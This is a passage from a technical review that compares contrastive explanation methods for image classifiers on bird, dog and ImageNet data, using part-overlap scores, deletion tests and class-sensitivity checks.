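| 1% | 34.1 | 61.2 | 4.8 |
| 5% | 34.9 | 66.8 | 4.2 |
| 10% | 35.3 | 68.5 | 3.9 |
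| 15% | 35.5 | 68.9 | 3.9 |
| 20% | 35.9 | 69.1 | 3.8 |
| 100% | 36.0 | 69.2 | 3.8 |

Better part matching brought a smaller improvement in naming the right attribute. Vandenhende and colleagues ran the attribute test described earlier with ResNet-50 on CUB-200, using only the first exchange. The top attribute distinguished the two species in 74.5% of cases for the matched search, 67.0% for the cell search and 46.7% for SCOUT. The matched search had about three times the cell search's Same-KP in that setting, but its attribute score was only 7.5 points higher.

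### Masks and rankings, 2025

Zhang, Yin and Lee tested WSAE-Net on CUB-200 and Stanford Dogs. The method restricts the search to the animal and ranks the query's cells by importance. They compared it with the earlier methods and with a 2023 method by Dervakos and colleagues, which focuses on finding a good counter image and does not favor similar cells. The entries again list Same-KP first, then Near-KP.

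| Dataset | Network | Exchanges | Dervakos and colleagues | Matched search | WSAE-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200 | VGG-16 | First | 26.5 / 69.1 | 39.6 / 73.5 | 38.4 / 75.2 |
| CUB-200 | VGG-16 | All | 20.3 / 57.1 | 35.3 / 68.5 | 36.5 / 70.3 |
| CUB-200 | ResNet-50 | First | 20.3 / 65.4 | 36.1 / 71.7 | 29.4 / 74.9 |
| CUB-200 | ResNet-50 | All | 15.9 / 55.6 | 30.2 / 60.3 | 29.1 / 61.9 |
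| Stanford Dogs | VGG-16 | First | 17.2 / 48.1 | 23.5 / 49.8 | 22.9 / 51.2 |
| Stanford Dogs | VGG-16 | All | 13.9 / 36.8 | 16.4 / 37.5 | 17.5 / 39.3 |
| Stanford Dogs | ResNet-50 | First | 18.6 / 49.2 | 22.6 / 51.2 | 23.2 / 54.3 |
| Stanford Dogs | ResNet-50 | All | 12.2 / 35.3 | 16.7 / 37.2 | 18.2 / 38.1 |

WSAE-Net has the highest Near-KP in every row, 0.9 to 3.2 points above the matched search. However, it had some help from the datasets' keypoints, which Zhang, Yin and Lee used to locate the animal for the segmentation model, whereas the other methods use no part labels. The segmentation masks cover the whole animal, so they don't show which cells contain keypoints.

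The two methods have similar Same-KP scores. Each scores higher in four of the eight rows, and seven of the differences are 1.5 points or less. In the eighth, the first exchange on CUB-200 with ResNet-50, WSAE-Net is 6.7 points behind. Differences of a point or two mean little, because what appears to be the same WSAE-Net configuration scores 27.5%, 29.1% and 31.4% in different tables of the paper. One of those tables also lists a Same-KP of 16.4% for the original cell search on dogs with VGG-16, while the main results list 3.7%. The 16.4% is probably a copying error, because it is the matched search's score.

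In the paper's ablations, as in the 2022 ones, Same-KP rose mainly when the similarity term was added. Adding the mask and the ranking to the original cell search on CUB-200 with ResNet-50 raised Near-KP from 50.9% to 57.6%, but Same-KP only from 6.8% to 6.9%. Adding the similarity term to WSAE-Net's ranking raised Same-KP from 22.5% to 31.1%. The printed formula is therefore puzzling, because it measures similarity with the classifier's own features, which had barely helped in 2022.

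Same-KP fell from 33.5% with no restriction by importance to 22.1% when the search could use only the query cells that held the top tenth of the total weight. The number of successful explanations fell from 4,407 to 2,413. (Zhang, Yin and Lee's commentary describes the retained cells as the lowest-weighted, but their formula keeps the highest.) The cells that matter most to the prediction were evidently harder to match with the same part of another bird.

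### Network, foil and region size

VGG-16 and ResNet-50 classify CUB-200 almost equally well, with accuracies of 81.5% and 82.0% in the 2022 experiments, so accuracy can't explain their differences in overlap. ResNet-50 had the higher PIoU in 2020, but its regions were four times as large as VGG-16's. When both networks used regions of 2% of the image, VGG-16 had the higher Same-KP for every method on both bird datasets. In 2020, ResNet-50 also needed twice the area VGG-16 did to reach a PIoU of 0.5, which suggests that VGG-16 has more overlap at equal region size.

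Vandenhende and colleagues attribute ResNet-50's lower scores to its larger receptive field, the area of the image that can influence one cell. This area is 299 pixels wide for ResNet-50 and 212 for VGG-16, while the photographs are 224 pixels wide. A cell outlined on the wing may therefore contain information from the head. Taking the cells from an earlier layer of ResNet-50 cut the average number of exchanges on CUB-200 from 8.0 to 3.2, which supports this explanation.

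Wang and Vasconcelos reached a different conclusion in 2023, finding that ResNet-50's regions were much more accurate than VGG-16's on CUB-200. They measured precision and recall against the list of distinguishing parts, though, so ResNet-50 may find those parts more often without finding the same ones in both photographs.

Only Wang and Vasconcelos compared similar foils with random ones, in 2020 and again in 2023. In all four comparisons from the 2020 experiments, PIoU was 0.01 to 0.04 lower with similar foils. The largest drop was for the cell search on VGG-16, from 0.13 to 0.09. In the 2022 supplement, Vandenhende and colleagues compared two ways of finding a similar foil, using either the classifier's confusions or the species' annotated attributes. On CUB-200 with VGG-16, the choice changed Same-KP from 8.3% to 8.6% for the cell search and from 35.3% to 35.6% for the matched search.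 Near-KP changed by 0.4 points or less. The two procedures often picked the same species, so these results don't show how the scores would change with a dissimilar foil.

### Baselines, class pairs and newer networks

None of these studies reports the overlap between shuffled or otherwise unrelated pairs of regions, so there is no measured lower limit for Same-KP with one counter image. The network trained on part labels gives an approximate upper limit. Wang and Vasconcelos came closest to measuring a lower limit when they replaced the trained network's weights with random ones. The explanations got worse, as they should, but the test measured precision and recall, not PIoU.

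The studies don't break the scores down by class pair either. The 2020 PIoU results have standard deviations of 0.00 to 0.02, which are far too small to describe the variation between individual pairs of photographs, because one-cell regions often overlap completely or not at all. An average Same-KP of 35% could mean that most pairs of species score near 35%, or that a third of them match almost perfectly and the rest hardly at all. Vandenhende and colleagues show three mismatches in their supplement, involving an odd-looking bird and birds whose distinctive parts lie outside the frame, so some of the variation probably comes from the photographs.

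All the scores come from VGG-16 and ResNet-50, two convolutional networks from the mid-2010s that Zhang, Yin and Lee still used in 2025. The scores may not carry over to vision transformers, where attention lets every patch use information from the whole image. This would probably make it even harder to say which part of the bird an exchanged cell represents.

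## What can a high or a low overlap score mean?

An overlap score measures how similar two explanations are without comparing either to the classifier, so a method could score well while misrepresenting how the classifier decides. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the classifier's output depends on. Both faithful and unfaithful explanations can overlap heavily or hardly at all. The classifiers in this table are invented.

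| | High overlap | Low overlap |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | The classifier separates cardinals from tanagers by the bill, and the method marks the bill on both birds. | The classifier recognises species A by its crest and species B by its tail band, and the method marks the crest on one bird and the tail on the other. |
| **Unfaithful** | The classifier relies on the leaves behind the bird, but the method marks the head on every photograph. | The classifier relies on the bill, but the method marks a wing on one bird and a leg on the other. |

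Dembinsky and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with single heat maps. Someone who sees an unexpected map can't tell whether the method or the classifier is at fault. A sensible-looking map can also mislead, because two faults can combine to produce one. In the bottom-left cell, a classifier that relies on leaves and a method that always marks heads together produce a pair of regions that most birdwatchers would accept.

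A match is stronger evidence that a method is faithful when unfaithful explanations rarely match. Suppose faithful pairs match 70% of the time. The imaginary method that marks heads in 80% of photographs matches 68% of the time simply because it marks heads so often. If we start with a 50% chance that the method is faithful, one match raises that chance to only 51%. If unfaithful regions matched just 7% of the time, as single parts picked at random would, the same match would raise it to 91%.

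### Maps that ignore the class

A method that highlights the head regardless of the class in question will produce matching regions across photographs. A researcher can detect this by comparing the method's maps for two classes on a single photograph.

*Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) applies layer-wise relevance propagation to a photograph of a zebra and an elephant. This method passes a class's score back through the network and divides it among the inputs. It gave the same map for both classes, covering both animals. Since the animals stand in different places, this looks like a fault in the method. Two contrastive versions marked only the animal whose class was being explained.

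Other methods do find different regions for different classes. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) describes a search for the smallest set of pixels that lets a network recognise a given class. In one scene, a vision transformer gave "ice cream" a probability of 0.47 and "chocolate sauce" 0.44, and the search found visibly different regions for the two.

In *CASE*, Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) tested class sensitivity on many more images. They sampled 1,000 validation images for each combination of network and dataset and kept those the network classified correctly. For each image, they made one map for the most probable class and another for the runner-up, then measured the share of the brightest 5% of pixels that the two maps had in common. They used a one-sided test to check whether the median share was below 50%.

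The table gives the p-values for networks trained on ImageNet. A value below 0.05 counts as evidence that the maps differ by class. A value near 1 means the shares were mostly above 50%.

| Method | ConvNeXt | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 | DenseNet-201, last convolution | DenseNet-201, final normalisation layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.87 | 1 | 1 | < 0.0001 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.018 | 1 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | 1 |
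| LayerCAM | < 0.0001 | 1 | 1 | < 0.0001 | 1 |
| Score-CAM | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | 1 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 |
| Ablation-CAM | 1 | 1 | 1 | < 0.0001 | 1 |
| CASE | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 |

Excluding the last column, the five established methods failed in 10 of 20 cases, even though the standard was lenient. A method whose maps always shared 45% of their selected pixels would pass, while two random selections of 5% of the pixels would share only about 5% of them.

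High overlap between a method's maps for two classes makes a match across photographs much less informative, because the method would have marked much the same region if asked about the other class. But it doesn't prove that the method is wrong, because the two most probable classes often look alike. Even accurate single-class maps may overlap, as they would on the cardinal's red breast.

The DenseNet columns come from the same network and differ only in the layer. Williamson and colleagues found fewer than 20 active channels per class in the last convolution and around 1,050 in the normalisation layer. They suggest that a few selective channels make the maps more class-specific. But some of the class sensitivity of the last convolution's maps may come from their being incomplete. In the standard DenseNet-201, that layer supplies only 32 of the 1,920 channels that reach the classifier, so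 its maps leave out most of the evidence.

Williamson and colleagues also found that class sensitivity was a poor guide to whether a method highlighted the pixels that mattered most to the prediction. When they masked the brightest 5% of pixels in each heatmap on ResNet-50, the network's confidence fell by an average of 0.141 for CASE and 0.136 for Grad-CAM, not a significant difference. On VGG-19, LayerCAM failed the class test but produced the largest fall, 0.154 against 0.132 for CASE. (They also write that Grad-CAM++ beat CASE there, but its fall in their table is only 0.102.) They point out that removing evidence shared by both classes can reduce confidence more than removing evidence for only one.

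These were all single-class maps on one image, not paired regions, but SCOUT builds its regions from similar maps. If the maps for A and B are identical, with value $a$ at each location and a maximum of $M$, SCOUT's score is $a(M - a)c$. When the confidence factor $c$ is constant, the score peaks where $a = M/2$, usually in a band around the brightest spot. If that spot is the head on both birds, SCOUT will mark the area around the head on both, and PIoU may be high. A method that subtracts the maps would give zero everywhere, which would make the problem obvious.

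### Scoring a method on its own objective

The matched search by Vandenhende and colleagues favours exchanges between cells that show the same part. Its higher Same-KP therefore partly measures how well the search meets its own objective.

The matching network was never given the part labels, so the higher score shows that it can match parts, but not that the classifier compares them. Vandenhende and colleagues varied the weight $\lambda$ on the preference and found that Same-KP rose until about 0.4 and then levelled off, while the number of exchanges went up. With an extremely large weight, the search would pick the best-matched cells whatever the classifier computed, and Same-KP would measure only the matching network.

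Vandenhende and colleagues also defend matched parts by arguing that they help people learn. They hired 25 crowd workers to learn to distinguish 155 pairs of bird species. The workers saw 10 pairs of photographs with everything outside the marked regions blurred, then classified test photographs. To keep the comparison fair, every method used one counter image.

| Training photographs | SCOUT | Cell search | Matched search |
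|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 77.4% | 76.7% | 80.5% |
| Pairs on which the matched search had the higher Same-KP | 62.8% | 64.3% | 82.1% |

The gap is much wider in the second row, mostly because the other two methods did worse. The matched search gained only 1.6 points, so mismatched regions seem to confuse learners more than extra matching helps them. This is a good reason to show people matched parts, but it isn't evidence that the explanations are faithful to the classifier. Labelled drawings from a field guide might teach the same species well without containing any information about it.

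Eriksson and colleagues noticed a similar problem with Wang and Wang's weighted contrast. That method explains a class's probability, and all the results in its favour use class probability as the measure of success. Eriksson and colleagues think the method would obviously beat the same method applied to the logit on that measure. They consider Wang and Wang's proof the useful result.

A method can also build in *low* overlap. CASE takes the gradient for one class and removes the component that lies along the average gradient of the classes the network most often confuses with it. The effect is easiest to see with two classes that each serve as the other's only contrast class. If their gradients are $g_A$ and $g_B$, CASE uses

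$$g_A^{\perp} = g_A - \frac{g_A \cdot g_B}{\lVert g_B \rVert^2}\, g_B \qquad g_B^{\perp} = g_B - \frac{g_A \cdot g_B}{\lVert g_A \rVert^2}\, g_A$$

If the cosine similarity of the original gradients is $s$, the similarity of the new ones is exactly $-s$, ignoring a small constant that prevents division by zero. Two classes with nearly identical gradients, at 0.9, therefore end up with nearly opposite ones, at −0.9. This is true for any network, so some of CASE's success on the overlap test follows from its formula. The main experiments used three contrast classes, which needn't include the runner-up, so the effect there is less exact. Varying the number of contrast classes from one to ten barely changed the overlap.

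Antisymmetry, the exact reversal of a map when the two classes are swapped, gives no information about what the classifier has learned. A margin map has this property even if the network's weights are random. A method can also have it without using the image. For example, it could assign each class a number and make the map for "A rather than B" a fixed checkerboard multiplied by A's number minus B's. Swapping the classes then flips every sign, and the maps even satisfy additivity across three classes.

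### Correct explanations that don't overlap

A classifier may recognise species A by its crest and species B by its tail band. Suppose it has a feature for each marking, equal to 1 if the marking is present and 0 if it's absent, and that the margin of A over B is 4 × crest − 4 × band. The crest contributes 4 in favour of A on a photograph of A, and the band contributes 4 in favour of B on a photograph of B. The absent marking contributes nothing in either photograph. Accurate explanations would therefore mark the crest on A and the tail on B, giving a PIoU of 0.

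However, this result depends on treating absence as zero. A researcher could instead measure each feature against its average over the two photographs, which is 0.5. On the photograph of A, the missing band then counts in favor of A, because the margin would have been lower with an average amount of band.

| Comparison point | A's photograph, evidence for A | B's photograph, evidence for B | PIoU |
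|---|---|---|---|
| Feature absent (0) | Crest 4, tail 0 | Crown 0, tail 4 | 0 |
| Average (0.5) | Crest 2, tail 2 | Crown 2, tail 2 | 1 |

The crest counts as part of the crown here. Both rows use the same classifier and add up to the correct change in the margin. They differ only in the comparison point, yet PIoU goes from its lowest possible value to its highest. Methods that multiply activations by gradients, such as SCOUT's, use the first convention, because a feature with zero activation gets a score of zero. Lipton's difference condition is closer to the second, since it requires a contrastive explanation to cite an absence as well as a cause.

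For scenes, a mismatch may be unavoidable. A classifier might recognise a kitchen by its oven and a bedroom by its bed, but the kitchen has no bed to mark. One could mark the empty floor where a bed might go, but an annotator would label that "floor". Wang and Vasconcelos accept this asymmetry in their reference lists for scenes.

The usual reply is that closely related species have the same parts, so their differences should be differences of attribute, as with the Laysan albatross's yellow bill and the sooty albatross's black one. This is a reasonable expectation under certain conditions:

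- Both photographs show the part clearly.
- The species differ in only a few parts. If they differ in ten, an accurate method can mark the bill on one bird and the wing on the other.
- The classifier responds to both versions of the part. If it has a feature for yellow bills but none for black ones, a method that treats absence as zero will mark the bill only on the Laysan albatross.

A researcher can use the annotations to check the first two conditions, which concern the birds and photographs, but not the third, which concerns the classifier. A low score is therefore more suspicious for two species that differ only in the bill than for two that differ all over, but even then it doesn't prove that the explanation is wrong.

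The existing measurements don't clearly support the reply. If similar species left the classifier fewer parts to choose from, overlap should be higher for similar foils than for random ones. In the 2020 experiments, PIoU was slightly lower for similar foils. This result isn't decisive, because similar species should have fewer parts on the reference list, and PIoU may count only listed parts.

### Cues that the annotations don't name

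Part overlap measures only cues that annotators have marked. Suppose a classifier separates a streaked sparrow from a plain one by texture. An accurate method might mark streaks on the first bird's breast and smooth feathers on the second bird's back. Both regions show texture, but their PIoU is 0 because the parts have different names.

Backgrounds cause a bigger problem. If a classifier separates a seabird from a woodland bird by the water and leaves behind them, accurate regions contain no bird parts. Wang and Vasconcelos criticise the cell search for sometimes highlighting "irrelevant cues, such as the background", but the classifier may be using the background even though it isn't part of what makes a bird an albatross. A method that avoids the background will look better and score higher, even if it hides a shortcut the researcher would want to know about.

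Identifying the right region isn't always enough either, because one region can have several relevant properties. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, studied this problem with sparse autoencoders, networks that split an image model's internal representation into thousands of features, each active on only a small share of inputs. Two features can be active on nearly the same regions but represent different things, such as whether a pattern is present and how dense it is.

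Gu and colleagues explained each feature using up to three kinds of evidence: images that activated it strongly, images that barely activated it, and reconstructions that show how an image changes when the feature is turned down or up. A language model either wrote a one-sentence description from this evidence or used the images directly. It then picked which of two new photographs activated the feature more, so guessing would be right half the time. Gu and colleagues also scored the descriptions by IoU, which measures how well the region matching the text overlaps the region where the feature is active. The results below cover 200 features and 1,000 pairs of bird photographs.

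| Evidence | IoU of description | Accuracy with description | Accuracy with images |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-activation images | 0.240 | 62.9% | 63.4% |
| High-activation images and reconstructions | 0.234 | 64.7% | 65.4% |
| High- and low-activation images | 0.248 | 67.3% | 69.4% |
| All three | 0.232 | 67.1% | 72.9% |

IoU varied only from 0.232 to 0.248, while accuracy with images rose by 9.5 points. The evidence that gave the highest accuracy had the lowest IoU. But the IoU scores apply to the written descriptions, so the fair comparison is with the accuracy of those descriptions, which varied by only 4.4 points. With 1,000 pairs, each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, or more if the five pairs for each feature tend to succeed or fail together. This comparison still suggests that IoU misses something, but less strongly than the image results do.

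Gu and colleagues' numbers don't transfer to PIoU, because their score compares a description with a region on the same image, while PIoU compares parts across two photographs and uses no text. They also suspect that the models that match text to images handle fine details of birds poorly, which isn't a problem with human part labels. The underlying reason for the numbers, which does apply to PIoU, is that a score based on location can't separate two properties found in the same place, such as the colour and shape of a bill.

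### Replacing the foil

A simple control is to replace the foil with a third class and see whether the overlap changes. The usual score compares the region for "A rather than B" on a photograph of A with the region for "B rather than A" on a photograph of B. The control replaces the first region with the one for "A rather than C" on the same photograph of A, then compares it with the unchanged second region, using the same region size as before.

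This test is stricter than shuffling pairs of photographs because it changes only the question and keeps the pose, the visible parts and the method's tendency to highlight heads the same. If the score doesn't change across many photographs, the original overlap probably had little to do with B.

Ideally, C differs from A in the tail, while B differs from A in the bill. If the classifier uses these differences, the regions should move from the bill to the tail, and the overlap with the bill on B's photograph should fall. Researchers could pick such species using the CUB-200 attributes, but they would need a stricter list of distinguishing parts than the top 80%. A very different C is a poor choice because it may hardly change the map, as with most of the 999 foils for the bullmastiff.

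For the matched search, the control would separate the classifier's contribution from the matching network's. The researcher would keep the same photographs and the same preference for similar cells, but choose as the first exchange the one that most raises the probability of C instead of B. If Same-KP for that exchange stayed near its original level, most of the score would come from the matching network and from parts that stand out regardless of the foil.

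The score may stay unchanged even when the method works, because the classifier may use the bill to separate A from every other species. To check for this, a researcher can run the same method on photographs like the one of the zebra and the elephant, where the evidence for each class is in a different place. If the map doesn't move there either, the method is probably ignoring the class. If it does move, the classifier may be relying on the bill in each comparison.

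A drop in the score shows that the method responds to the foil, but it could still be marking the wrong part of the image. To check this, the researcher has to change the marked part and see whether the margin between the two classes changes.

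## Which other tests show that an explanation reflects the pairwise decision?

The most direct test is to remove the marked region and run the classifier again. The margin of A over B should fall if the region supports A over B, and rise if it supports B over A.

For the invented bird from earlier, the wing adds 3 to both logits, the throat adds 2 to B's, the crest adds 3 to A's, and nothing else contributes.

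| Removed | Logit A | Logit B | Margin of A over B | Margin of B over A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 5 | +1 | −1 |
| Crest | 3 | 5 | −2 | +2 |
| Throat | 6 | 3 | +3 | −3 |
| Wing | 3 | 2 | +1 | −1 |

Removing the crest changes the prediction to B, while removing the throat increases A's lead. Removing either the crest or the wing lowers A's logit by 3, so they would seem equally important if we measured only that logit. Measuring the margin between A and B shows that the wing has no effect on the choice.

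Removing a region from a single photograph tests both directions of the comparison at once, but when there is one photograph of each class, the region in each needs its own test. If the classifier relies on the background, masking the heads in both photographs would barely change either margin, even if the heads match well.

Real networks don't simply add up contributions. If a crest and a black mask are each enough to identify a cardinal, removing one may change the network's output little, although removing both would change it a lot. Researchers therefore often remove evidence in several steps and plot the result as a curve.

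### Deleting concepts

Visser and colleagues tested their contrastive concept importance, which divides the margin among ten visual patterns per class, on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They deleted concepts in two ways. One sets a concept's coefficient to zero and rebuilds the activations from the remaining concepts. The other starts from the original activations $\mathbf{a}$ and subtracts whatever lies along the concept's direction $\hat{\mathbf{w}}$, a vector of length 1:

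$$\mathbf{a}' = \mathbf{a} - (\mathbf{a} \cdot \hat{\mathbf{w}})\,\hat{\mathbf{w}}$$

For beagle against English foxhound, the margin moved in the directions predicted by the signed rankings. The curves also changed direction partway, as Visser and colleagues expected, because each ranking lists the concepts that favour one breed before those that favour the other.

They then removed the top two concepts for each of 202 class pairs, using the original activations. They measured deletion lift, which is the margin change in the predicted direction minus the change from a rival ranking. If removing the top two concepts in the contrastive ranking moved the margin by 2 and removing two random concepts moved it by 0.5, the lift would be 1.5. Lift was positive over random concepts, and lift over the ordinary single-class ranking was clearest for concepts that support the foil. This makes sense because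 a single-class ranking for "beagle" already places strong beagle evidence near the top, but its scores have no sign and can't identify a pattern that favours foxhounds.

Some of this success follows from the arithmetic. If only a linear layer remains, let $\mathbf{v}$ be the fact's weights in that layer minus the foil's. A concept with coefficient $u$ and direction $\mathbf{w}$ then scores $u(\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{v})$, and deleting it from the rebuilt activations lowers the margin by exactly that amount. Deleting it from the original activations changes the margin by $-(\mathbf{a} \cdot \hat{\mathbf{w}})(\hat{\mathbf{w}} \cdot \mathbf{v})$. If neither the activations nor the directions contain negative numbers, $\mathbf{a} \cdot \hat{\mathbf{w}}$ can't be negative, so deleting a concept with a positive score can't raise the margin, nor can deleting one with a negative score lower it.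 Deleting two concepts together weakens this guarantee, but the test is still unlikely to contradict the scores. The more informative result is that single-class and contrastive rankings differ enough in a real network to affect the margin differently.

Both kinds of deletion have side effects. Rebuilding the activations loses some information, although Visser and colleagues say it preserves the ranking and direction of the scores. Subtracting a direction avoids rebuilding but can remove parts of other concepts. Suppose concept 1 points along (1, 0), concept 2 points along (0.6, 0.8), and a photograph contains only concept 2. Deleting concept 1 changes the activations from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 0.8), which can change the margin even though the photograph didn't contain concept 1.

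### Does the concept concern these two classes?

A concept that affects the margin between beagle and foxhound might also affect much broader distinctions, such as dogs against everything else. Visser and colleagues measured this with WordNet, the hierarchy of word meanings that ImageNet's classes come from. After removing the top two contrastive concepts, they computed

$$S = \frac{\Delta_{\text{fine}}}{\Delta_{\text{fine}} + \Delta_{\text{group}} + \epsilon}$$

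where $\Delta_{\text{fine}}$ is the size of the change in the margin between the two classes, $\Delta_{\text{group}}$ is the size of the change in the margin between a group, such as dogs, and all classes outside it, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the beagle–foxhound margin changes by 1 and the dog margin by 3, $S$ is about 0.25. Equal changes give about 0.5.

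They did this for 12 target classes, choosing foils progressively further away in the hierarchy. For beagle against foxhound, specificity was low when the group was dogs or carnivores, so the concepts that best separated the two breeds also contained a lot of general evidence for "dog". Specificity tended to rise as the foil became more distant and the group broader, with consistently positive rank correlations across the target classes.

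The result is evidence of how the network represents hounds, but it's weaker evidence for the concept scores. A distant foil shares little evidence with a beagle, so removing almost any strong beagle concept would change the margin between the two classes considerably. Running the same test with two randomly chosen concepts would show how much of the pattern depends on the contrastive ranking. The formula also uses absolute changes, so a concept gets the same specificity whether the margin moves in the predicted or the opposite direction.

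### Blurring parts of the photograph

Wang and Wang removed pixels instead of concepts. They used VGG-16 networks fine-tuned on five collections of similar-looking classes: birds, aircraft, food, flowers and cars. They included only photographs whose second most probable class had a probability above 0.1. For each of the top two classes, they kept only the regions with positive values on its map, or only those with negative values. They blurred the remaining regions or filled them with zeros or the average colour.

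Their score is each class's share of the top two classes' combined probability, so it depends only on the margin between them. The table shows the results for Grad-CAM maps on CUB-200 with blurring. The weighted maps are Wang and Wang's contrastive version, and the last two rows come from the reproduction by Eriksson and colleagues.

| Class | Whole image | Supporting regions kept, ordinary map | Supporting regions kept, weighted map | Opposing regions kept, ordinary map | Opposing regions kept, weighted map |
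|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top class, 2022 | 0.710 | 0.752 | 0.845 | 0.440 | 0.248 |
| Runner-up, 2022 | 0.290 | 0.406 | 0.776 | 0.418 | 0.137 |
| Top class, 2025 | 0.712 | 0.747 | 0.858 | 0.428 | 0.271 |
| Runner-up, 2025 | 0.288 | 0.461 | 0.759 | 0.402 | 0.199 |

Keeping only the regions that the weighted map marked as supporting the runner-up class raised that class's average share from 0.290 to 0.776, well above that of the class originally ranked first. With the ordinary map, the runner-up's share rose only to 0.406. The weighted map did better in all 120 comparisons, which covered the five datasets, two mapping methods, two classes, three fills and two kinds of region.

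Keeping only the regions that the ordinary map marks as opposing a class should lower that class's share, but the runner-up's share rose to 0.418. This happened on every dataset, with both mapping methods and all three fills, probably because damaging a photograph removes evidence for both classes and pulls their shares towards 0.5. The top class's fall to 0.440 with the ordinary map is therefore weak evidence that the map found the right regions. Its fall to 0.248 with the weighted map is much stronger evidence, because the remaining regions must clearly favour the other class.

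For one photograph, the network ranked northern fulmar first and black-footed albatross second. Blurring the regions that the weighted map marked as evidence against albatross raised the albatross probability from 0.221 to 0.835. When Wang and Wang used the ordinary map to choose the regions instead, the albatross probability fell below 0.05.

They also tested the explanations without removing anything from the images, by changing the pixels very slightly in the direction that each explanation indicated would favour the target class. Across 50,000 ImageNet photographs and nine networks, the weighted version raised the class's probability and the network's accuracy most. Raising only the target class's logit often didn't help, because the same changes could also raise other classes' logits.

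### What the reproduction confirmed

Eriksson and colleagues repeated the blurring test on only one of the five datasets, CUB-200, and confirmed the result. They made the comparison fairer by altering the same number of pixels for both maps, and found the same pattern with a third mapping method, XGradCAM. They couldn't reproduce the look of the original heat maps.

They also confirmed the test with slight pixel changes, but only after correcting errors in the printed equations and the limit on each pixel's change. The original researchers told them the limit had been 0.003, not 0.001 as published. In the corrected test, subtracting only the strongest rival also raised probability and accuracy, so the benefit isn't unique to weighting all the classes.

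The weighted map's advantage mostly disappeared when one class dominated. On photographs whose second class had a probability below 0.1, the top class started with an average share of 0.985. Keeping its supporting regions gave 0.981 with the ordinary map and 0.979 with the weighted one. There was still some difference for opposing regions, with 0.442 for the ordinary map and 0.351 for the weighted one. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that when no rival stands out, the rivals' maps largely cancel in the weighted average, leaving something close to the ordinary map.

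This limits the weighted method more than pairwise explanations. A map of the margin against one named foil doesn't average over rivals, so it keeps its contrast even when the foil is improbable. Eriksson and colleagues point out that such a comparison is useful when a network is confidently wrong and someone wants to know why it didn't predict the correct class.

### Scoring the whole deletion curve

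Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, propose the Contrastive Contrastivity Score, which summarises a deletion curve in one number. Class A is the network's prediction, and class B is the highest-scoring alternative from the same group, such as another kind of car. They take the map for "B rather than A", black out its brightest 10% of pixels, then 20%, and so on up to 90%. The score is the area under the curve of

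$$p_A(x_\alpha) - p_B(x_\alpha)$$

where $x_\alpha$ is the image with a fraction $\alpha$ of its pixels removed. The map should mark evidence for B, so removing it should keep A well ahead, and higher scores are better.

They compared ten methods, five on convolutional networks and five on transformers. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, the scores were:

| Method, adapted to compare two classes | Score |
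|---|---|
| Iterated Integrated Attributions | 25.07 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.64 |
| Score-CAM | 22.10 |
| SHAP | 15.91 |
| Integrated gradients | 13.48 |

Iterated Integrated Attributions, which some of the same researchers had developed, combines gradients from several layers. It ranked first on all four networks and all three datasets.

The score has a serious weakness because it doesn't subtract the starting gap. Suppose A has a probability of 0.98 and B has 0.01, so the gap starts at 0.97. A map that marks only empty sky could leave the gap at 0.97 for several steps, and even a perfect map couldn't raise it above 1. On confident predictions, a map therefore scores well mostly by avoiding A's evidence rather than by finding B's. Scores are also hard to compare across networks, because a more confident network starts with a wider gap.

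Subtracting the starting gap would solve only the second problem. A better check would also mask the map for "A rather than B", which should shrink the gap, whereas removing empty sky wouldn't shrink it much.

An earlier measure, the Class Deviation Score, had no foil at all. Wang, Wang and colleagues, in *Counterfactual-based Saliency Map*, introduced it in 2023 for methods that explain a decision by altering the image. For a target class $p$, an original image $x$ and an altered image $x'$, it is

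$$\text{CDS} = \frac{z_p(x) - z_p(x')}{1 + \text{average divergence of the other classes' outputs}}$$

An alteration scores well if it lowers the target's output without changing the pattern of outputs for the other classes. Wang and colleagues' method scored 5.2 to 6.0 across three datasets and two networks, compared with 3.2 to 4.4 for the next best method. They attribute the difference to explicitly designing their method to keep the other outputs unchanged, so the scores largely reflect what the method optimises.

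Elisha and colleagues object that the Class Deviation Score does not account for what happens to the foil. For a pairwise question, it can even penalise a correct explanation. For example, an alteration that turns a cardinal into a tanager should raise the tanager's output relative to the remaining classes, but this increases the divergence and lowers the score.

### The strongest competitor

Some methods compare a class with the average of all the others, which can hide a region's effect on the comparison with one particular class. Suppose removing a region lowers the score for "dog" by 3, the average score of the other classes by 1 and the score for "cat" by 4. The region seems to be good evidence for "dog" when compared with the average, but removing it raises the score for "dog" relative to "cat" by 1, so the region supports "cat" in that comparison.

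In *Beyond Mean Foils*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens with CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. They examined Cluster-based Concept Importance, which is unrelated to Visser and colleagues' similarly named method. It groups an image's patches into eight regions and picks the one whose removal most lowers the target's score.

They kept only the images in which the chosen region passed two checks. At least half of the region's patches had to be centred inside a box around the target object, and removing the region had to lower the target's score more than it lowered the average competitor's. They then checked whether any single competitor's score fell more than the target's. Each row below is for one version of CLIP, named by its patch size.

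| Photographs | Patch size | Images passing both checks | Failed against strongest competitor | Failed after excluding other classes labelled in the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 16 pixels | 17,726 | 64.4% | 63.2% |
| COCO | 32 pixels | 17,848 | 64.8% | 63.6% |
| VOC | 16 pixels | 1,209 | 42.3% | 40.9% |
| VOC | 32 pixels | 1,227 | 41.1% | 39.7% |

Other labelled objects in the photograph explain very few of the failures. Most of the failures are not near-ties either, since about 60% of the COCO regions and 35% of the VOC regions still failed when Liu and colleagues counted only gaps of more than 0.1 logits. COCO is harder partly because each image has 79 competing classes, compared with 19 in VOC.

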